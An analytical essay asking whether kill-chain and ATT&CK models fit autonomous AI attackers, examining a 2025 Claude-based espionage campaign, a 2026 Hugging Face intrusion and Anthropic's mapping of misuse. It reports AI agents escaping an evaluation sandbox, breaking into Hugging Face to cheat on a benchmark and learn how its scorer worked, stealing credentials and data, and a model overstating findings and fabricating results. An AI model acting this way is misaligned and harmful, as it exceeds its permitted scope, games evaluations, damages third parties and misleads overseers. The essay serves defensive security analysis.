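# Do staged models of cyberattack still fit autonomous AI agents?

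## What are staged models of cyberattack, and do they say that attacks happen in order?

A staged model of cyberattack divides an intrusion into phases or goals, such as choosing a target, getting in and stealing data. Security teams use these models to sort evidence after a break-in, decide which defences to buy and compare attackers. The two best known are the kill chain, which the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin published in 2011, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE began in 2013. People who test AI models for hacking ability have borrowed the same stages.

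Both models were developed from observations of human intruders. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the last result. It can look for weaknesses, exploit one and change its approach without waiting for anyone. Whether staged models still fit such an attacker depends on their original claims, which differ between the two models.

### The kill chain

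Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps form a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. The three focused on the "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded and trained group that pursues sensitive information over several years. They thought that anti-virus software had by then reduced the danger from self-spreading worms, and that the largest remaining risk came from intrusions that people operated by hand.

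The model divides an intrusion into seven stages. The table matches each stage to a real attempted intrusion on 3 March 2009, when five people received an email about an aerospace conference with a malicious PDF attached.

| Stage | What the intruder does | The attempt of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | The intruder picked five recipients and copied a genuine form from the website of the institute behind the conference |
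| Weaponization | Packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a backdoor into one file | The PDF held the genuine form, the exploit and a hidden installer |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | The email came from a webmail account in the name of a real employee of the institute |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code on the victim's machine | Opening the PDF would have set off a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had announced but not yet patched |
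| Installation | Leaves a backdoor, so that access lasts | The installer would have put a backdoor on the machine |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to a server that the intruder runs | The backdoor would have contacted an outside server through ordinary web requests |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | None, because the defences held |

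Hutchins and colleagues argue that because an intruder has to get through every stage, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They drew up a grid with the seven stages down one side and six kinds of response along the other (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), which a company can fill in with the defences it owns. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit and a patch can deny it. The company can then use the empty cells to decide where to spend money next.

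In this method, the order of the stages lets analysts get clues about several stages from one detection. If they catch an intruder at installation, they can assume that delivery and exploitation have already succeeded, and they work backwards to reconstruct how. If they catch a malicious email at delivery, they work forwards to determine what the attachment would have done, which may reveal an exploit or a backdoor that they had never seen.

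Those clues matter because intruders reuse tools and infrastructure. The same group sent a second email on 4 March and a third on 23 March, this time with a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, an unpatched flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders used the same backdoor and control server as before, and reached their webmail account from the same network address as on 4 March. The defenders blocked the attempt at delivery. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that even a major improvement at one stage is wasted if the intruder repeats something recognisable at another, and that to get past alert defenders, an intruder has to change everything at once, which takes a lot of resources.

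The argument is good, but its supporting case is a single campaign that the defenders happened to win. It also depends on features of human intruders that the paper takes for granted. They adapt between attempts, which gives defenders a day or several weeks to study what they have caught. Once command and control is in place, a person works with "hands on the keyboard". The seventh stage covers everything that person then does inside the network, including lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine or account to others. An intruder who does that has to look around, break in and establish a foothold again, so the kill chain already contained a loop within its last stage, which the model doesn't divide any further.

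### ATT&CK

MITRE built ATT&CK to give two teams a common list of things an attacker might do once inside a network, a narrower purpose than it serves now. The teams worked in a "living lab" on part of MITRE's own corporate network, where one imitated known attackers and the other tried to catch them from the data that the machines produced. The first version mainly covered Windows networks, according to the design document, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020).

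The catalogue distinguishes tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as extracting stored passwords from the operating system, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way a known group or piece of malware has used a technique in a real incident. The same action can belong to different tactics depending on its purpose. For example, Strom and colleagues list deleting files to cover tracks under one tactic and deleting files to cause damage under another.

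Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers office networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with entries for 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Separate, smaller catalogues cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and by April 2018 there were 219 techniques (MITRE, 2018). The number of techniques has barely grown since, at least partly because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 and moved a lot of detail into them.

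MITRE also changes the categories. Collection (gathering data) was originally part of Exfiltration (removing it). MITRE added Impact in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made a catalogue built around theft look incomplete. The April *Updates* (2026) report that MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The October release added some AI-related techniques.

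These revisions suggest that ATT&CK eventually names most attack methods, but Strom and colleagues say it is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. It draws largely on publicly reported incidents, and they acknowledge that most incidents never become public. They also warn companies against treating it as a checklist, because attackers keep finding new procedures for old techniques and nobody can know them all in advance.

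### Are ATT&CK's tactics a sequence?

MITRE's layout encourages people to think that attacks happen in order. The tactics are columns in a table, with Reconnaissance on the left and Impact on the right, and it is natural to read across. A guide from the security company F5 (2021) described the 14 tactics of the time as being "in a logical sequence, indicating the possible phases of an attack".

MITRE rejects the reading of ATT&CK as an ordered sequence. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the tactics as "unordered" and explain that one intrusion need not include all of them, since attackers' goals change during an operation. The kill chain, by contrast, "uses ordered phases".

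The design document is less explicit. Strom and colleagues define a tactic without giving it a place in a sequence, and they treat tactics as "tags", several of which can apply to one technique. They mention that attackers often combine Execution (running their own code) with initial access and also with lateral movement, so it would be hard to give Execution a single position in a sequence. But they also introduce ATT&CK as reflecting the "various phases of an adversary's attack lifecycle", and they separated Collection from Exfiltration partly because the two can happen at different times. F5's reading therefore had some basis in MITRE's language, even though the FAQ rules it out.

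Every attack follows a weaker kind of order, because some actions depend on others. An intruder cannot copy out a file before reaching it, or move on from a machine before controlling it. Actions that don't depend on each other can happen in any order or at the same time, so an intruder can collect files on one machine while still looking for a way into the next.

The kill chain requires more than this. Hutchins and colleagues write that an intruder can act on their objectives "only now, after progressing through the first six phases". Some earlier staged models were even stricter. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*, which reviews their history, describes one in which no stage could begin until the previous one had finished.

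### Four claims that a staged model can make

Someone who uses a staged model may be relying on any of four claims. These are worth distinguishing because evidence against one may not count against the others.

- Naming: the model's terms can name every action that an attacker takes.
- Order: the actions come in the order of the model.
- Separation: a defender can block each stage, or a tester can measure it, on its own.
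- Bottleneck: the hardest stage limits the whole attack.

ATT&CK depends mostly on naming, with the caveats above, and on separation, since its entries for techniques include their own advice on detection and mitigation. It does not specify an order. The kill chain depends on order and separation, but it is weak on naming because seven terms are too few to describe individual actions in much detail. Strom and colleagues also criticise high-level models of this sort for not showing how one action relates to another.

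Neither founding document makes the bottleneck claim. The claim matters here because people who evaluate AI models want to know which part of an attack holds attackers back, and whether AI removes that obstacle. The idea of measuring the effort each stage takes is old, however. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* credits McQueen and others with a model of five fixed stages (reconnaissance, breach, penetrate, escalation, damage), which they turned into a graph to find the weakest links, as measured by the time an attacker would need to get through.

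The zero-day case at Lockheed Martin counts against the bottleneck claim. The intruders had an unknown PowerPoint flaw, which was presumably the hardest thing for them to get, but they failed because they reused parts that would have been easy to replace.

Suppose an attack must pass seven stages, once each, with an independent 90% chance of success at each stage. The whole attack then succeeds about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If a defender reduces the chance at any one stage to zero, the attack cannot succeed, which is the kill chain's defensive argument. The bottleneck claim follows from the same arithmetic, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If one stage has a 20% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 20% chance.

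If the attacker can retry, ten independent tries at the 20% stage give an 89% chance of at least one success, so the stage barely limits the attack any more. A second route that avoids the stage weakens the argument further, because it works even if the defender blocks the stage completely. Real tries are not independent, though. An intruder who fails for lack of skill will mostly fail again, and each failure gives the defender another chance to notice. Still, the defensive argument and the bottleneck claim hold only if the attacker must pass through every stage and gets few tries at each, and a list of stages does not guarantee that.

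### The criticism from before AI agents

Security practitioners were objecting that real attacks do not go through seven stages in order well before anyone worried about AI agents. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) called Lockheed Martin's kill chain the "legacy" model. It quoted another practitioner, Patrick Reidy, who found the model excellent for attacks from outside but thought that it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who turns against the company has access from the start, so the delivery and exploitation stages may not apply.

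Outsiders skip stages as well. Microsoft describes the kill chain as linear but notes that attackers "don't always follow every stage" of it. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit and perhaps no backdoor. Repeating stages is just as common, because an intruder who moves laterally has to redo earlier steps on each new machine. A group of several people can also work on several machines at once, each at a different stage.

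Skipping, looping and parallel work don't affect the claim about naming, because a repeated or early action still has a name. They do contradict the strict form of the claim about order. The practical problem is with separation, because an intruder with a valid password bypasses the defences a company has placed at delivery and exploitation, no matter how good they are. Hutchins and colleagues, however, presented their model in the context of computer espionage, and the attacks in their case study did come from outside, by email, with a malicious file. They left open whether intrusions belonged to a broader class of problem.

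Some responded to the criticism by building longer chains. Malone's expanded model continued past the breach and included a separate chain for manipulating the target system. Paul Pols went further with the Unified Kill Chain, which he designed in his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks* (Fancy Bear is a Russian state hacking group). Microsoft dates the model to 2017 and describes it as a combination of the kill chain and elements of ATT&CK. It has eighteen phases and lists those inside the network separately instead of grouping them into a final stage. The phases have an expected order, but attackers can skip some and return to others. This makes the model more realistic but weakens the old defensive argument, because blocking a phase that attackers can skip no longer guarantees that the attack will stop.

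MITRE, by contrast, gave up on a general order. Its Attack Flow project provides a notation for the sequence of a particular attack, which MITRE's *Attack Flow v2.2.7* (2022) describes as "a language for describing how cyber adversaries combine and sequence various offensive techniques". MITRE's *Attack Flow v3* (2022) explains that the project was motivated by a mismatch in which defenders usually track one action at a time while attackers use several in sequence.

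Strom and colleagues had credited ATT&CK itself with conveying the relationships and dependencies between an attacker's actions. Cunningham and Robbins (2026), who introduced version 4 of *Attack Flow* in July 2026, start by conceding that a list of techniques does not show how the actions relate, what made the next step possible or where a defender could have interrupted it.

An analyst who uses Attack Flow draws an incident as a diagram of actions, conditions and decision points. In version 4, software can draft the diagram from a written report. A machine-learning model then suggests techniques that tend to occur with those already in the diagram, in case the analyst overlooked one or nobody detected it. The analyst is supposed to check the draft and the suggestions against the evidence.

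The criticism of the kill chain doesn't apply to Attack Flow, which records the order of steps in each incident instead of setting that order in the model. This is useful to investigators, but less useful than it looks for deciding whether staged models fit AI agents, because a notation flexible enough to describe almost any attack predicts very little about the next one. The software's suggestions of techniques that occur together are an exception, but they are based on reports and detection data from past attacks.

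### Agents and interleaving

A language model by itself produces only text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is the code and tools that let it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects the scaffold to become what distinguishes dangerous attackers from others, because it lets them "chain together attack stages autonomously". Orchestration means deciding which actions to take, in what order and on which target, and passing results from one action to the next. A person, a fixed program or the agent itself can do this.

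Interleaving means that actions from different stages alternate or overlap in time. An agent might examine a machine, try a weakness there and fail, then use what it learned from the failure to guide another examination. Meanwhile, a second copy of the agent could be at a different stage on another machine. An agent is in continuous operation when it moves between reconnaissance, exploitation and adaptation in no fixed order and without waiting for a person.

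Human intruders also interleave stages, so interleaving alone is not a new objection to staged models, but an agent's pace may be. The intruders of March 2009 waited a day before sending their second email and almost three weeks before sending the one with the zero-day, and Lockheed Martin's analysts used that time to learn what to block. An agent can adapt several times within a single attempt. The dependencies between stages still apply to it, since it cannot steal a file it has not reached. But the defensive argument of 2011 also made good use of the pause between attempts, which was a habit of human intruders rather than a dependency.

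## What have recorded operations by AI agents looked like?

Few detailed public records exist of AI agents attacking real networks. Nearly all of them come from the victim, the developer of the model or a firm that sells security services, each of which has an interest in how the attack is described. Three cases have enough detail to compare with the staged models. People approved the main steps in an espionage campaign from 2025, but nobody did so in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a criminal case that Google reported in September 2026, the attacker wrote instructions in advance and left agents to carry them out. These differences in human involvement explain much of why some of the attacks look more orderly than others.

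### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to hack organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

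Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, the model carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct one by one. But Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

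In one worked example, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of the model's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. In another, extracting and sorting the contents of a database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. If the shortest human times went with the shortest model times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time. That is less than Anthropic's overall estimate, presumably because people also set up each campaign by choosing the targets and convincing the model that it was helping with defensive testing.

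After that, people mainly approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided which data to take out and keep. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar arrangement in another intrusion, where a person set the objectives and made the important decisions while specialised agents did the work and adapted as they went.

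Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

1. Campaign initialization and target selection
2. Reconnaissance and attack surface mapping
3. Vulnerability discovery and validation
4. Credential harvesting and lateral movement
5. Data collection and intelligence extraction
6. Documentation and handoff

This looks like a kill chain in large part because of the approvals. If a person has to sign off before exploitation starts, reconnaissance of that target has to come first. The group's software also tracked the state of each attack and managed the transitions between phases. The order therefore reflects how the group chose to supervise its agents and is weak evidence about what the agents would have done without supervision.

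Even with supervision, the phases were not strictly sequential. The agent wrote documentation throughout the campaign, so the sixth phase is a type of work rather than a period of time. In the example of finding and exploiting a weakness, the agent finished by surveying the victim's internal services, which is reconnaissance again. In the database example, it created a backdoor account after extracting the first account details but before downloading the full results. In the kill chain, creating a backdoor belongs to installation, two stages before any theft. The agents also worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each, so the campaign had no single current phase.

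The model often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The group had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also gave the group a practical reason to keep people at the approval points. More reliable models would weaken that reason, although a state-sponsored group might still want a person to decide how much risk of exposure to accept.

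Anthropic has the only detailed records of this campaign, and they cover only the use of Claude. Anything the group did by hand or with another company's model is missing, which could make the automated share look larger than it was. The evidence dates from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was.

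In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI explains that it had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models left their test environment and went on to attack Hugging Face. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

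OpenAI started the evaluation, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the steps of the attack. The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face's security team cut off access.

Accounts of the attack differ on how many agents carried it out. Hugging Face describes the intruder as one autonomous agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number at roughly 700. They carried out their investigation for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and worked from OpenAI's own records. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. These agents communicated through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

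The agents also handled the orchestration, which people and software had shared in GTG-1002's campaign. Some agents assigned tasks to others, which often delegated parts of them further. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other coordinators became more important once the attack on Hugging Face was under way.

Investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, but they disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's reference solutions. OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents were already confident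 that their task was impossible, and OpenAI confirms that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

This disagreement affects which ATT&CK tactic an analyst would choose, even though the log of commands would be identical either way. Copying a private benchmark file counts as collection if the agents wanted the solutions, but it is closer to reconnaissance for a different target, OpenAI's evaluation, if they wanted clues about the scorer.

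### Do the stages hold at the scale of days?

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. The exact total is 17,613 actions, according to the interactive replay of the same title (2026).

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian technology company, breaks the total down by day and gives each day a label. Its five figures add up to exactly 17,613. They also fit the replay's description of the daily volume as "bimodal" with a spike on the third day. The counts therefore look sound. The table sets noze's labels, slightly shortened, beside other events that OpenAI dates to the same days.

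| Day | Actions | Share | noze's label | Also on that day, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the test environment, building a command channel | Agents began to store material in an outside user's account |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Low-volume reconnaissance | An agent found 14 exposed user credentials and shared them |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Cloud clusters, supply chain, network pivot | Agents read internal files, ran their first code on Hugging Face's servers and built another command channel |
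| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Internal network, stolen credentials, source control | Agents copied out private files of 16 MB and 731 MB |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Exfiltration, persistence, cleanup | Agents modified a private code repository |

Read from top to bottom, the column of labels roughly resembles a staged attack, with preparation first, then movement through the network, then theft. Part of that order was necessary because some steps depended on earlier ones. The agents needed credentials before they could upload anything to Hugging Face. They also had to run code on a server before they could take it over, and they needed that control to reach the clusters (groups of machines managed together). OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

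Wijk and colleagues found the same progression in the agents' messages. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work and tried to run code on those servers. One succeeded that afternoon, and the agents began discussing how to spread through the clusters. Stages therefore describe what most of the agents were working on, over hours as well as days.

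The labels noze gives to the days of the operation describe it only roughly. Agents exfiltrated the 16 MB file early on 12 July, a day before the one noze labels "exfiltration". They had obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers even earlier, before running any code there, which is out of order in the kill chain. By noze's account, they had also built a self-restoring foothold across eleven machines by the evening of 11 July, two days before the day labeled "persistence".

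The replay labels the first day, 9 July, "Initial access, foothold, C2 established", where C2 means command and control, but on that day the agents had reached only a third party's system. They entered Hugging Face on 11 July, which fits the company's statement, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The attack therefore included at least two rounds of gaining access and setting up control, and a single sequence of stages can describe them for only one victim.

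### What happens at the scale of single actions?

Daily totals cannot show whether actions from different stages were interleaved. The total and the label for 11 July would be the same whatever order that day's 7,677 recovered actions came in. Those actions average one every 11 seconds over 24 hours, so there could have been many switches between stages that day.

The descriptions of particular events show agents interleaving stages of the attack. On 11 July, one agent confirmed that it could make a server run a command but did not go through with it. Separately, another agent tried a new way of reading data from the servers. Soon afterwards, an agent returned to the first method and ran code. Early on 12 July, some agents were extending their control to another cluster while others were copying out secrets.

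Some agents also skipped most stages of the attack. OpenAI describes one GPT-5.6 agent that took a stolen credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent did not need to find a weakness or install anything, because others had already done so. Its record alone would contradict almost any staged model, but within the group, the later step still depended on the earlier one, since an agent had to steal the credential before another could use it.

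How well a staged model fits depends on whether we treat the attacker as one agent or all 700. The group as a whole has to complete some steps before others, but an individual agent is much less constrained because it can start from what the others have found. Human teams also share results, but here hundreds of agents could use a discovery within hours, and some joined the attack very soon after first finding the board.

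### How far do the analysts' labels create the order?

If an analyst labels each day of an operation by its most common activity, one stage can seem to end and another begin when the mix of activity has barely changed. Suppose that 40% of one day's actions are reconnaissance, 30% are lateral movement and 30% are theft, and that on the next day reconnaissance falls to 30% while lateral movement rises to 40%. The label changes from "reconnaissance" to "lateral movement" because of a shift in 10% of the actions. This method will produce a sequence of five labels from any five days of activity.

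Analysts have also divided this intrusion in different ways. noze divides it into five days. Hugging Face's replay has nine phases in two stages, and charts each phase as a bar from its first sighting to its last. This format is an improvement because it allows phases to overlap, but each bar also covers any gaps in the phase's activity. Elastic, a security software company, condenses the same events into foothold, escalation, credential harvesting and lateral movement. All of these are reasonable summaries of the same log, and nothing in the log shows which boundaries are right.

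Hugging Face ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to help reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. The times of the actions come from the logs, but grouping them into stages is an interpretation. A language model was probably trained on a lot of security writing organised by the kill chain and ATT&CK, so it may tend to sort events into those stages. A human analyst with the same training might do the same.

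The stages also depend on where the record starts and ends. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins early on 9 July, but OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were already asking one another for material hosted on Hugging Face. Some of the reconnaissance therefore came before the first action in the reconstruction, and two days before the "reconnaissance" day. The record ends because the defenders cut off access, so the last stage is whatever the agents were doing on 13 July.

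The daily volumes can also be interpreted in more than one way. noze interprets them as a slow search for a way in, followed by a rush once the agents had found one, which fits the jump from 1,135 actions to 7,677. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched additional sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have raised the numbers anyway. They also found that a large fraction of the agents stopped around the start of 12 July, including every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified. They do not know why. The fall to 3,892 actions on 12 July may therefore have been due more to runs ending than to the agents completing a stage.

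On balance, the dependencies between major steps are real and would appear under any sensible set of labels. The agents seemed to do one kind of thing per day mostly because of the labels.

### Google's reports on attack frameworks

Google's evidence is less informative about the order of steps, but it concerns attackers who meant to do harm, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion resulted from an evaluation. In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, published *From Prompting to Autonomy*. The report draws on the group's own tracking, activity that Google's platform defences detected, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

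The main case dates from the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then assembled a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The framework compromised thousands of credentials. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours.

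Accounts differ on whether AI agents also carried out the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says they did. SiliconANGLE, SecurityBrief Asia and CyberInsider all place the break-in before the attacker put the framework together, which seems more likely and would mean that these agents did not carry it out. Once the framework was running, it could handle errors without an operator.

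The agents followed the attacker's written playbooks for scanning and for harvesting credentials. The playbooks set the order of the steps in advance, and the agents seem to have decided mainly how to recover when something failed. Their autonomy was narrower than that of the agents at Hugging Face, which chose the target and decided how to divide the work among themselves. The operation was also narrower, because mass collection of credentials covers only part of an attack chain. The six hours are therefore not directly comparable with the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

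The Hugging Face intrusion is the most informative of the three cases about continuous operation, because it is the only one in which people did not set the sequence of the agents' steps. It is also odd, because the attackers included a model trained for unusual persistence, hundreds of copies were running at once, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. A criminal who had a limited budget and feared being caught might run fewer agents and give them tighter instructions.

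Google reports that use of such frameworks is spreading. According to CyberInsider's account of the September report, both criminals and state-backed hackers are building agentic systems, while SecurityBrief Asia describes attackers as still testing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, refers to recent "highly-automated intrusions" that used ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks, which are meant for attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That would include an attacker who uses a chatbot to write emails, so it doesn't show how many are running agents.

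## Does MITRE's catalogue of techniques capture what sets autonomous attacks apart?

ATT&CK names most of what AI agents have done on victims' networks, but it has no entry for an agent deciding what to do next. Anthropic pointed out this gap after mapping misuse of its own models onto the catalogue. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All of the recorded activity fitted into ATT&CK, but the techniques an account used gave little indication of whether it was dangerous.

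### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarised each account's activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

Guru and colleagues call the observations "actions", but each one probably records only that an account used a technique at least once. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. If repeated uses counted separately, the average should be much higher, since GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, carried out several operations per second at its peak. The dataset therefore seems to show which techniques each account used, but not how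 often, how fast or in what order. Those are the main ways an agent running continuously would stand out.

Anthropic then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
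| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve attention, so they add the three scores instead. If someone with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody has found a victim yet, an account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60 instead of zero.

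They acknowledge that the score does not predict success. It also does not show which factors produced it. An account can reach 60 because its user showed skill and intent but harmed no one, or because a novice did a lot of damage by accident.

### An ordinary profile with the maximum score

GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is more than the median account but about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

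Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was part of the risk score, so Anthropic removed it before comparing the two. It found a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score.

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues think that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature and well-funded operation. A model can now supply much of the expertise. CyberScoop says Anthropic's September threat report reached a similar conclusion, that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored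 hackers had over lone criminals. But that report also draws on misuse of Claude, so it is not independent confirmation.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to orchestration. The agent ran tools itself, chose what to examine next, adapted to unexpected systems and used stolen credentials to move through a victim's cloud environment. The researchers argue that ATT&CK has no identifiers for "autonomous killchain orchestration, real-time pivot decisions" or execution without human intervention.

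GTG-1002 is an imperfect example of the first of these because people approved the moves between major phases. The study lists "autonomous execution within stages" among the features that set the group apart, and reports that a person directed the final download of data. The campaign is better evidence of autonomy within a phase than of an agent running a whole attack.

The perfect fit between the observations and ATT&CK is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method made any other result unlikely. Anthropic searched its summaries for tactics, techniques and procedures, so a decision about what to do next would probably never have been recorded as an observation. The result still supports the claim that ATT&CK can name what attackers do.

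### Most accounts used AI for preparation

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system), exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of observations. The missing category for orchestration hardly matters for most of these accounts. Someone who asks a model to write malware and then runs it by hand is still a human intruder with a new way of getting tools, and ATT&CK already covers malware development under its Develop Capabilities technique.

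The 6.5% is the share of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, not the share of attackers who moved laterally. Others may have done so by hand or with another company's model, and Anthropic's bans may have stopped some before they got that far.

Other figures could make the misuse look more advanced than it was. Guru and colleagues report that 30% of accounts used AI for process injection, which means running malicious code inside a legitimate program. They describe the AI's role as writing the code, but an analyst would assign the same technique if an agent had broken into a machine and injected the code itself. Likewise, 56% of accounts have the label Data from Local System, which could refer to an actual theft or to a script that someone planned to run later.

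A technique in MITRE's catalogue describes what happens to the victim's systems. Its label alone does not show whether a model carried out the technique or only helped someone prepare, so two accounts with identical technique profiles could differ completely in how much the model did. This is a more basic problem than the lack of an entry for orchestration.

Attackers' use of AI inside networks may be growing. Between the first and second halves of the year, account discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) rose 8.9% and automated exfiltration rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6% and development of capabilities fell 12%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards later parts of the attack. The full study describes the shift more cautiously as "subtle", with heavy use in early stages and light use in late ones throughout the year.

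The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. The data end in March 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and the release of several stronger models, so the 6.5% figure may already be out of date.

### Does autonomy raise the score by definition?

Anthropic awards some points for autonomy, so it can't treat the resulting score as independent evidence that autonomy makes attackers dangerous. In the vulnerability part of the score, agentic coding tools and the programming interface to the model get the highest marks because of "their potential to automate actions". GTG-1002 scored 100, which requires full marks in all three parts, so the potential for automation must have contributed to its score.

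GTG-1002's use of Claude Code cannot explain why it scored higher than most other accounts, because 80% of them also used Claude Code. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Either the choice of interface adds few points to the score, or differences in other parts of the score offset those points.

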